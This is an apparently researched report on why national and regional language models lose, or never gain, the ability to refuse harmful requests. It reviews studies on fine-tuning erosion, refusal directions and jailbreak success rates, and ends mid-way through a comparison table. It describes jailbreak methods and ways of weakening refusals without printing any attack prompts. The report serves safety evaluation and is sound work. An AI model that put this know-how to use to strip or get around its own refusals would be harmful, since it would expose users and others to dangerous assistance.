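# Safety training gaps in national and regional language models

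## What is a national or regional language model, and where does its safety training come from?

A national or regional language model is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that a domestic or regional institution builds or adapts for the languages of its own country or region. Universities, companies, supercomputing centres and ministries have produced such models for Basque, Swedish, Thai, Yoruba and many other languages, and often call them "sovereign" models. Most projects download a model that someone else built and whose weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) are public, then train it further on text in the local language. The downloaded model is the project's starting model.

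Large companies train their chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A school or government office that offers a national model to the public will generally want it to refuse such requests in the local language. Whether it does depends on which starting model its developers picked and what they did afterwards.

*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed academic papers, policy reports, industry memos and interviews, found no accepted definition of a national model, and proposed a working definition with three criteria. First, a domestic company or institution develops the model, typically with public funding or in line with a national AI agenda. Second, the developers use training data gathered locally or selected to reflect the country's languages, culture and values. Third,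 they present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mostly English-centred models.

These criteria are broad. Chae and colleagues count Alibaba's Qwen2 as a sovereign model, partly because Alibaba stresses its scores on Chinese-language tests. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of sovereign AI projects, uses a narrower definition. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* requires government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests and material public investment. The index also covers only governments outside the United States and China, as one of its makers, Chavez (2026), explains in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, so it excludes Qwen2. The broader definition is more useful for discussing safety, because a model funded by a bank can lose its refusals in the same way as one funded by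 a ministry.

### How a chat model gets made

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is a pretrained base, a model that has only learned to predict text and has had little or no training to refuse requests. It has learned languages and facts, including facts about how people do harmful things. Given a question, it continues the text plausibly, which might mean answering the question or adding more questions like it. Continued pretraining is more of this text-prediction training on an existing model. National projects do it with large amounts of local-language text.

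The model then goes through instruction training, a form of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of example requests and answers). This teaches the model to respond to questions by answering them.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Developers can include refusals among the example answers. They can also collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same request with the better one marked, and adjust the weights to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. A model that has gone through instruction training is called an instruct model. It has normally had some safety training, though the amount varies between developers. All of this training changes the same set of weights, and no separate component handles refusals, so later training can change the refusals too.

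### Three routes to a national model

The easiest way to build a national model is to fine-tune an instruct model. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* (2025) this way, fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on about nine million instruction-text pairs in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Refusals in such a model come initially from the original developer, here Alibaba, though the project can add its own. How many of the original refusals survive the new training is an open question.

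Some projects also put an instruct model through continued pretraining. The HiTZ research centre at the University of the Basque Country made *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2* by training Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on a large Basque corpus. HiTZ started from an instruct model because this gave better results than starting from a pretrained base in its experiments, which included the preferences of 1,680 participants. On safety, HiTZ notes that Latxa may carry the same biases, risks and limitations as Llama 3.1, but does not address whether the further training weakened the safety training Latxa inherited from Meta. The model card gives accuracy scores on multiple-choice tests and a third place, behind Claude and GPT-4, in a public evaluation against other models, neither of which measures refusals.

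Basque is not among the eight languages Meta supports in Llama 3.1, according to the copy of Meta's documentation in NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B*. Meta makes developers who add a language responsible for safe use in it. So when HiTZ began, Meta had not vouched for the starting model's refusals in Basque.

A project can instead continue pretraining an existing base model and then do its own instruction training. AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3 model with eight billion weights on a further 227 billion tokens of Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. This took 30 days on 92 graphics processors, according to AI Sweden's *Llama-3-8B*. The instruction training took only 12 hours on eight nodes of a supercomputer and used data from a group called 42labs, according to AI Sweden's *Models & Resources*. AI Sweden does not mention safety training on that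 page, and leaves any necessary guardrails to the organisations that use the models.

Refusals in AI Sweden's instruct model could therefore come only from what 42labs put into the example conversations. An organisation could still add a guard model, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks unsafe ones. This would protect only the organisation's own service, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the guard model.

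LatamGPT, a much larger model for Latin America and the Caribbean, follows the same pattern. The LatamGPT Team's 2026 model card, in a copy that StudioRose95 posted, describes continued pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B base on about 297 billion tokens from 20 countries, followed by fine-tuning for instruction following and conversation. The card lists no safety-training stage. Whoever builds a product on the model is responsible for filters, usage policies and safety evaluations. The fine-tuning data may still contain some refusals, since a short model card is weak evidence of what is in several hundred thousand examples.

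A model trained from scratch does not inherit refusals from an earlier model. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its 40-billion-weight model, ALIA-40b, from scratch on 9.37 trillion tokens of computer code and text in 35 European languages, and later added a few hundred billion more. The centre published the pretrained base model separately. The *ALIA-40b Model Card* warns that this base model has had no instruction tuning or alignment with human preferences and may produce unsafe output, and it strongly recommends further training before deployment.

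BSC-LT's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606*, the card for the 2026 instruct version, describes the centre's own further training. The centre trained the model on about 714,000 example conversations and then on some 70,000 preference pairs, roughly a quarter of them about safety. To make the safety pairs, human annotators wrote seed requests, and other language models expanded these into 18,033 harmful requests across 12 categories of harm. Several models answered each request, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored the answers for severity of harm. Spanish and Catalan have more than 5,000 requests each, Galician has 2,667, Basque has 2,227 and English has only 1,867. A project that does its own safety training can choose the languages in which it teaches refusal, and BSC-LT chose mainly the languages of Spain.

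The available counts of how many projects take each route are incomplete. By Chavez's count in January 2026, 40 of 50 government-backed model projects had disclosed their approach: 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. By June the index held about 63 model projects. CNAS classed 21 of them as trained from scratch and knew the starting model of 25, of which 14 used Meta's Llama family. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) gives the from-scratch share as about 40 percent, but 21 of 63 is a third, so the two figures presumably use different denominators. None of these counts distinguishes projects that started from a pretrained base from those that started from an instruct model, since "Llama" could mean either.

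Model cards do not always show whether a developer started from a base model or an instruct model. The card for *N-ATLaS-LLM*, Awarri Technologies' 2025 model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and English, lists the starting point only as "Llama-3 8B". Awarri fine-tuned the model, which is part of a Nigerian government initiative, on about 392 million tokens of instruction data and lists training on human feedback as future work. The sample conversation on the card uses the chat format of Meta's instruct models, which suggests that Awarri started from one but does not prove it, since anyone can copy the format.

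### Losing refusals and never having had them

A project that starts from an instruct model inherits that model's refusals, but further training can remove them, so the team has to check how its own training changes this behaviour. A project that starts from a pretrained base has no refusals to inherit and has to teach them itself. Either project may release a model that explains how to make a weapon. In the second case, this can happen even if the local-language training goes perfectly, and it would be wrong to blame the local-language text for destroying safety behaviour that the model never had.

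A model built from a pretrained base may still pick up refusals from another model. Fine-tuning data often contain answers written by another chat model. BSC-LT, for instance, used DeepSeek-V3 to answer real people's prompts from a public collection of chat logs, and if DeepSeek-V3 declined some of them, its refusals may have gone into the training set. A team can also continue pretraining a base model and then add, weight by weight, the difference between the original maker's instruct and base models. This carries over some of the maker's chat behaviour, possibly including refusals. We can therefore only presume that a particular model built from a pretrained base never had refusals, and a test could show otherwise.

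### Measuring a loss

The basic quantity is the unsafe-answer rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in an unsafe way. For a project that began with an instruct model, the loss is a subtraction:

loss = unsafe-answer rate of the adapted model − unsafe-answer rate of the starting model

Both rates have to come from the same requests, in the same language, with the same judge, which is the person or system that decides whether an answer is unsafe. When there are thousands of answers, researchers usually use a separate language model, called a judge model.

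Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A project fine-tunes an instruct model for language X, then puts the same 200 harmful requests, written in X, to the starting model and to the adapted one. The pairs of answers fall out like this:

| | Adapted model safe | Adapted model unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model safe | 122 | 54 |
| Starting model unsafe | 8 | 16 |

The starting model gave unsafe answers to 24 of the 200 requests (12 percent), and the adapted model to 70 (35 percent), a loss of 23 percentage points. Both models answered 16 of the same requests unsafely. After adaptation, 54 requests got worse and 8 got better, a net increase of 46 unsafe answers, or 23 percent of the 200 requests.

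The team can also use the disagreeing cells to estimate the uncertainty in the result. With n requests, of which b got worse and c got better, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. That is about 3.6 points here, so a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 16 to 30 points. With only 20 requests and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 1 point to 45, and the team would know little more than that results had probably got worse.

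A fair comparison of the adapted model with the starting model tests both in the same language. Suppose the starting model gives unsafe answers to just 3 percent of the same requests in English. Comparing the adapted model in X with the starting model in English would show a loss of 32 points, although 9 of those were there in X before the project began. The wording of the requests has to match too. Many papers call the unsafe-answer rate the attack success rate, often after rewording the requests to get past refusals. Chae and colleagues put each of ten harmful requests into 75 ready-made prompts designed to do this, known as jailbreaks, collecting 750 answers per model. A rate from such requests is not comparable with a rate from plain ones. Rates from translated tests, which put an English safety test into the local language, are also not comparable with rates from locally written tests,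 in which native speakers write requests about harms in their own country.

Even a careful comparison with the starting model can mislead when that model barely speaks the language. In a study by Chae and colleagues, native speakers rated the fluency of Meta's Llama3-8B in Thai at 1.0 out of 5. Garbled text rarely helps anyone do harm, so a judge may well mark it as safe. Training such a model to write good Thai could therefore raise its unsafe-answer rate even if it refuses just as often. It helps to count refusals and incoherent answers separately.

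The opposite error is to reward a model for refusing everything, which would bring its unsafe-answer rate to zero. Testers therefore also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process. Refusing these because of the resemblance is called over-refusal, and the same paired comparison can detect it.

For a model built from a pretrained base, subtracting the base's refusal rate measures how much refusal the project taught. People usually want to compare such a model with the instruct model that the original maker built from the same base. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* does this for benchmark scores, comparing LatamGPT with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Because the two models were trained separately from the same base, a lower refusal rate in LatamGPT would mean that it was taught less refusal than Meta's model, not that it lost earlier safety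 training.

Pretrained base models and their instruct versions are easy to confuse. Chae and colleagues found AI Sweden's instruct model easier to jailbreak than Llama3-8B, which they describe as its base model. But the Llama3-8B in their list of tested models is Meta's instruct version, while the model tree for AI Sweden's *Llama-3-8B-instruct-q8-gguf*, a compressed copy of the Swedish model, leads back to Meta's pretrained base. The gap matters to a Swedish agency choosing between the two models, but it is not evidence that training on Nordic text weakened Meta's refusal training, because AI Sweden started from a model that never had that training.

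## Why can training on harmless local-language text weaken refusals?

Researchers have known since 2023 that training a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning with 330 harmful requests from 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer for harm from 1 to 5. The paper's "harmfulness rate" counts only answers that scored 5, so it leaves out less harmful answers that an ordinary unsafe-answer rate would include.

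One pass through Alpaca raised this rate from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Dolly raised it somewhat less, from 0.6 to 12.1 percent for Llama-2 and from 4.5 to 23.9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but more passes through the data did not necessarily do so. Both models' refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other kinds of request.

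Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations, but their experiments don't show which is right. The models might have forgotten their safety training, or training on helpful answers might have made them more likely to answer than refuse, since almost every request in Alpaca and Dolly gets an answer. Both datasets are in English, so refusals weakened even without a new language. A project that trains on Basque or Thai adds a new language to whatever caused this.

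### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A language model picks each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that begins "I cannot" will probably end as a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 percent of 330 harmful requests. The pretrained base version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1 percent when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way rarely go on to give instructions.

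Safety training can take a shortcut here. It can bring the unsafe-answer rate close to zero just by making a refusing opening very probable, with little change to anything later in the answer. To check whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the next-token predictions of the instruct model and its base at each position k. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

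D(k) = Σ P_instruct(v) × log [ P_instruct(v) / P_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and both models are given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. D(k) is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, D(k) was much larger over the first few tokens than later. After those first tokens, the instruct model continued the harmful answer much as the base model would have.

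Later fine-tuning can undo a change that sits in so few tokens. For a request x with an example answer y, fine-tuning reduces the loss

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where t counts the tokens of the answer. A token that the model did not expect adds more to the loss and tends to change the weights more. Qi and colleagues measured this on harmful training examples and found that the first few tokens produced the largest losses and the largest changes. They argue that the opening tokens also matter when the data is harmless.

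Their best evidence for the harmless case is an experiment that penalised changes to the model's predictions, heavily for the first five tokens of the answer and lightly for the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama-2's unsafe-answer rate from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. With the penalty, the rate rose to only 3.2 percent, and the summaries were almost as good. Training on database queries gave 15.4 percent without the penalty and 3.2 percent with it. Because the penalty was concentrated on the first five tokens, this suggests that the damage came mainly from changes there rather than later in the answer. But the same harmless data hardly affected Gemma, whose rate went from 1.8 percent to between 2.0 and 2.9 percent under ordinary fine-tuning. So harmless data can weaken one model's refusals far more than another's, even when both models refuse mainly through their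 opening words.

A uniform shift in how responses open can also weaken refusals very unevenly. Write the probability of a refusing opening as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and suppose that harmless training lowers z by 2 for every request. A refusal rate of 99.3 percent (z = 5) falls only to 95 percent, but a rate of 82 percent (z = 1.5) falls to 38 percent. These figures are made up, but the same arithmetic may explain why refusals fell more on some topics than others in the 2023 experiments. It also suggests that a project should worry most about languages in which its starting model was already close to answering harmful requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports something similar in languages with little digital text. Instruct models still represented harmful requests as harmful internally, but less strongly, so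 the signal less often reached the level associated with refusal.

Newer work qualifies the idea that safety training reaches only the first few words of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. This signal appears mainly when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and only weakly in the answer's own words. The model seems to keep detecting the harm without acting on it. The depth of safety training also depends on the method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting safety examples in stages suppressed unsafe wording between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. A national project usually cannot tell how deep the original developer's safety training went.

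### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Another line of research looks at the model's internal state before it writes anything. As the model reads a request, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers average these over many harmful requests, average them again over many harmless ones, and subtract:

v = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

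The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that one such direction largely controls refusal. Weakening it made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones too.

If refusal depends on something this small, training could damage it by accident, even if no example mentions anything harmful. The weights that produce these activations also handle things like grammar and vocabulary. When training adjusts them for Basque verbs, a harmful request may produce a weaker activation along the refusal direction, or later layers may respond less to that direction.

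Refusal probably involves more than a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crime and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of them had nearly the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a common core and add features specific to each kind.

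*SafeEvo* (2026) departs further from the single-direction account. It tracked the circuits behind refusal, which are sets of connected components inside the model, as Meta's Llama-3-8B base model went through safety training. Several different circuits could each produce refusals, and they shared only some components. These circuits changed gradually during training. The base model already had a refusal circuit before any safety training, and after several training steps, similarity to that circuit had fallen to about 0.60.

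Redundancy of this kind should protect refusals, because harmless training would have to disturb several circuits at once. But circuits that drift during safety training may well keep drifting when a national project trains the model further. Refusal is also hard to protect even when we know where it is located in the model. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced refusal to certain layers, but protecting those layers did not reliably preserve it.

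### Forgetting what the new data never rehearses

Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The loss function above contains only the new examples. If none of them involves a refusal, a weight change that improves the model's Thai lowers the loss even if it ruins the model's refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats weakened refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting and applies remedies from research on forgetting. In its tests, attack success rates rose for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after training on school maths problems, on sentences labelled by sentiment, and on computer code.

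Behaviour that appears more often in a model's training should be harder to erase, and *Safety Pretraining* (2025) gives some support for this. It compared models trained on safety material during pretraining with models first trained on it during instruction training. All had low attack success rates at first. After further training on harmless school maths, the rate nearly quadrupled in the models with late safety training and rose only marginally in the others. The result fits the first-words explanation equally well, since pretraining on safety material could also have extended the refusal behaviour beyond the first words of a response.

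In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the human-written answers with answers from Llama-3.2-1B, the small Meta model they were about to train. The model gave unsafe answers far less often after training on its own answers than after training on the human ones. The first pass through its own Dolly answers made it slightly safer, although it later lost some of its safety. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from what is new in the data rather than from the fine-tuning process itself.

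Their test rules out the mechanics of training as the cause fairly well, but it does not show which kind of newness in the answers matters. The gradient of log P(y | x) averages to zero over answers that the model generates itself, so a large set of them gives the weights almost no consistent push at the start, whatever the topic. Human answers differ from the model's own in facts, style and length, and any of these differences could have weakened refusals by moving the weights further. The cause matters a lot for a national project. If style is to blame, the team can rewrite its training answers in the starting model's style, but it cannot avoid new words and grammar, because teaching them is the purpose of the training.

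Forgetting alone does not explain all the results. It predicts a greater loss of refusals with more training, and the evidence for this is mixed. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that extra passes over the data did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate, while Fraser and colleagues found that the rate either rose or stayed at its new, higher level. Forgetting also does not explain why some models refuse more after harmless training, unless they have become worse at everything. The explanations overlap. The drift may go unchecked because the new data lacks refusals, and it may appear first in the opening words of a response. The first-words explanation has the most direct support because protecting those words prevented most of the loss, though that experiment used a model from 2023.

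### The same thousand examples in nine languages

All the experiments so far trained models on English or code. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested what changes when the harmless data is in another language. They generated 1,000 English requests with answers, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog, so every language version had nearly the same content.

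They trained six instruct models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, two each from Google's Gemma-3, Meta's Llama-3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 families. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained each model on each of nine languages with three random seeds, using one pass through the data and then, in separate runs, three passes, for a total of 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 trained models. Adding the six originals and 27 models for checking other settings brings the total to 357.

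The safety test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 plainly worded harmful requests on 44 topics. Each model faced it in English and in the language of its training. Google Translate produced the other versions, and native speakers reviewed every request and rewrote those that had gone wrong, so this was a careful translated test and not a locally written one. A second program translated the answers back into English for the judge model. The unsafe-answer rates that Hawkins and colleagues give for the smallest models, in percent after one pass through the data, show how little the three families have in common:

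| Model | Training language | English test, before → after | Test in training language, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | (same test) |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | (same test) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
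| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | (same test) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

After training, Gemma-3-1B refused fewer harmful requests in all nine languages except Irish. Qwen3-0.6B gave fewer unsafe answers in every language except Chinese. It had few refusals to lose, since it answered 83 percent of the harmful English requests before training. After training, it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that it was breaking down rather than becoming safer. When they tried five passes through the data, unsafe-answer rates frequently fell to zero, which they also attributed to collapse.

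Gemma-3-4B is the most worrying case for a national project. Training in English hardly changed its rate of unsafe answers on the English test, and training in other languages generally lowered it. But on tests in the training language, the rate rose sharply. After training on Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. A team that ran only the standard English test after this training would probably have concluded that the model had become safer. Llama-3.2-3B's rate on the English test rose whatever the training language, but on tests in the training language it rose for only four of the nine languages, which were English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.

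Hawkins and colleagues found that in two-thirds of cases, the rate of unsafe answers grew by a larger factor when they trained and tested a model in a local language than when they did both in English. The models usually started from lower rates outside English, so a smaller rise in percentage points could still be a larger ratio. Gemma-3-1B's rate grew 2.5-fold in Hindi and 2.2-fold in English, but it rose by 25 percentage points in Hindi and 35 in English. The two-thirds figure is good evidence that English results do not predict local ones, but weaker evidence that local-language training produces more unsafe answers overall.

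A team apparently can't rely on ordinary ability scores to detect weakened refusals. Hawkins and colleagues compared changes in refusal with changes in scores on a short version of MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of knowledge. In Gemma-3-1B, unsafe answers and test scores tended to rise together. In Llama-3.2-1B, unsafe answers rose as scores fell, and in several other models the unsafe-answer rate generally fell while scores held steady or improved. A good score on a Thai or Yoruba knowledge test is therefore not a reliable sign that a model still refuses harmful requests.

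The study also measured how far training had moved each model's harmful-versus-harmless direction, v in the formula above. In both Llama models, the smallest movements went with the largest rises in unsafe answers, the opposite of what would be expected if the movement caused the loss. In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, small movements went with extra refusals, while larger movements went with refusal rates closer to the original. English training moved the direction furthest in five of the six models but often changed behaviour least. The measure is rough because it used 88 English prompts, one layer per model and a projection onto two dimensions, but it suggests that a team could not judge the damage from the distance alone.

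Translation problems make some of the results less certain. Native speakers who sampled the training data judged 17 percent of the Irish translations inaccurate, against 2 percent or less in every other language. Translating the models' answers back into English worked in at least 91 percent of sampled cases for most languages, but in only 74 percent for Irish and Tagalog. In the two smallest Llama and Gemma models, languages with more text online had larger rises in unsafe answers on the local test. This is uncertain evidence that small languages are at lower risk, because Irish had both the least text of the nine and the worst data. Models trained on it may have refused more because they had learned bad Irish.

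The training settings were also fairly aggressive. With a gentler setting for the added weights, Gemma-3-1B's Portuguese rate was 42.5 percent instead of 60.3, still well over twice the original 17.7. Hawkins and colleagues then used the gentler setting on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights, training in English and Hindi only. On the English test, Llama again gave more unsafe answers and the Qwen models again gave fewer, though this time English training did more harm than Hindi training for Llama.

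### What one test of one checkpoint can show

Training depends partly on a random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples, so changing only the seed produces a slightly different model. A single model's answers can also vary, depending on the sampling temperature, which sets how often it picks a less probable token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token. At 0.7, it can refuse a request on one try and give a harmful answer to the same request on the next.

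Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 separately on Alpaca and Dolly, using about 14,600 examples from each. They repeated every run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Together with runs on answers the models had written themselves, this gave 150 checkpoints, which they tested on the 440 English requests of SORRY-Bench. Every combination of model and human-written data ended up with a substantially higher unsafe-answer rate than the starting model, but the exact rate varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four passes gave unsafe answers to 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. Results also varied when the same checkpoint was tested repeatedly, generally more after fine-tuning than before.

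Temperature made less difference on average. Llama gave somewhat more unsafe answers at 0.7 than at zero, and Mistral showed no clear effect. But the ranges for the Llama seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with a single trained model could have concluded the opposite.

It is unclear which versions of the two models Fraser and colleagues started from. They describe both as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the pretrained versions. If they started from those, the rise in unsafe answers is poor evidence about the loss of a developer's safety training, and the test with self-written answers is weaker evidence about forgetting. The spread between seeds would still show how repeatable a result is.

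A range of nine points over five seeds corresponds to a standard deviation of about four points, if the results are roughly normally distributed. The difference between two models, each trained once, would then have a standard deviation of √2 × 4, or nearly six points. A team comparing two ways of preparing its Swahili data could therefore see a ten-point gap by chance. The nine-point range is the worst case Fraser and colleagues found, so the usual spread is probably smaller. But a team with one run of each version cannot tell how large its own spread is.

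If a team is about to release a particular checkpoint, it needs to test exactly that checkpoint, not models trained with other seeds. It should try each request several times at the temperatures users can choose. A model that answers a certain request unsafely 5 percent of the time will pass a single try 95 percent of the time, while 20 tries will catch it about 64 percent of the time. If the team instead wants to know whether its training method is safe, it needs several runs with different seeds. If it retrains the model after testing, even with the same data and settings, the old result does not show that the new checkpoint is safe.

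Fraser and colleagues also looked at how bad the unsafe answers were. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, one Llama checkpoint produced a harmless remark about the economy, which the judge model still counted as a fulfilled request. A Mistral checkpoint answered the same request with a list of crude abuse. Both answers count equally toward the unsafe-answer rate, so a team should read a sample of the answers itself.

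### From a thousand examples to billions of words

National projects train on far more text than any of these experiments used. AI Singapore fine-tuned SEA-LION on about nine million instruction pairs, 9,000 times as many as Hawkins and colleagues used per language. AI Sweden's continued pretraining used 227 billion tokens. The amounts alone suggest that refusals are more likely to weaken, since more training can change the weights much further.

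Continued pretraining also uses a different kind of text, mostly news articles, web pages and books rather than requests and answers. Such text does not directly train the model to open its answers in a new way, so if refusals depend mainly on the opening words, a billion tokens of Basque news might do less damage than one would expect from the amount of text. But if forgetting is the main cause, a long stretch of training without any refusals should be about the worst thing a project can do. Web text may also contain harmful material that instruction data leaves out. Theory does not settle how these effects combine, and experiments on continued pretraining have mostly measured something slightly different.

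*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tested whether the text used in continued pretraining affects later safety training. Two copies of a pretrained model were trained on 500 million more tokens, one on web text and the other on text about safety. Both then went through identical fine-tuning, first on example answers and then on preference pairs. Both copies lost some of their refusals during the preference stage, but the copy trained on safety text lost fewer. In one setting, it ended up refusing 69.1 percent of harmful requests, against 59.0 percent for the copy trained on web text. It had shown no consistent lead before the preference stage, so a test at that point would have missed the effect. The experiment is relevant to projects that add their own safety training to a pretrained base, but it does not show what happens to refusals that a model already has.

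*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers similar evidence. One billion tokens of continued pretraining, partly made up of texts about well-behaved AI systems, still influenced the model's behaviour after all later training. Models that got this material only at the end of pretraining gave misaligned responses 15.2 percent of the time, close to the 13.2 percent for models that got it throughout. These rates measure how often a model showed bad intentions of its own, not whether it refused a user's harmful request.

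The closest match to a national project is *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study that adapted Gemma-3 to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. The team removed toxic and harmful material from the training text, then continued pretraining the base model on 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori, a third of them English in each case. They fine-tuned the result on instructions and merged it with Google's instruct model, partly to keep that model's safety behaviour. They state that merging preserves this behaviour without further alignment training, but they tested knowledge, reasoning, reading and translation, not refusals, so the study does not show whether it did.

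Researchers at the HiTZ centre, which makes the Basque model Latxa, built 17 variants of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights for *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (Sainz, Perez and colleagues, 2025). They varied the starting model (pretrained base, Basque-trained base or instruct model) and whether training included English instructions, Basque instructions or about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque text. They added no safety training and expected the variants built on Meta's instruct model to keep its safety behaviour. To check, they wrote matching Basque and English requests, some unsafe and some that only look unsafe, and counted unsafe answers and over-refusals. Comparing the original instruct model with a variant whose only added training was on Basque text can isolate the effect of continued pretraining in both languages.

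In the Basque study, Sainz and colleagues had Llama 3.1 Instruct itself generate four million English instruction examples, rather than taking them from people or a stronger model. They used only one million because this gave better results overall. Their Basque-trained base model then translated examples into Basque. The results of Fraser and colleagues suggest that the English examples should disturb refusals less than human-written ones would, because the model is learning from its own answers. The Basque translations may carry more risk because at least their wording is new to the model.

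Comparisons of finished models cannot separate these effects. When researchers compare a Thai Typhoon model or AI Sweden's Nordic Llama with an earlier model, they measure the combined effect of the local-language text, the instruction data and any added safety training. To find out which training step weakened refusals, developers need to save a checkpoint after each step and test every checkpoint on the same requests, in English and in the local language.

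## Do national models refuse less often than the models they were built from?

Some do and some don't. The evidence comes from a handful of comparisons, most of which use a relative of the national model rather than the exact model its developers started from. Under jailbreaks, AI Sweden's Nordic model gave harmful answers 4.5 times as often as Meta's Llama 3. In Indonesian, one of two Southeast Asian models that probably descend from Alibaba's Qwen family gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as Qwen, while the other did so about half as often.

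### Two relatives of Llama 3

Chae and colleagues built their jailbreak test on ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech or discrimination, self-harm, and sensitive history. Every model received each request once in plain form and 75 times inside a jailbreak. These are the counts of harmful answers for the models with about eight billion weights:

| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to 10 plain requests | Harmful answers to 750 jailbreaks |
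| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3-8B (instruct) | Meta | 0 | 117 (15.6%) |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCB 10X, Thailand | 1 | 255 (34.0%) |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 5 | 531 (70.8%) |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 242 (32.3%) |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 | 274 (36.5%) |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral AI, France | 2 | 552 (73.6%) |

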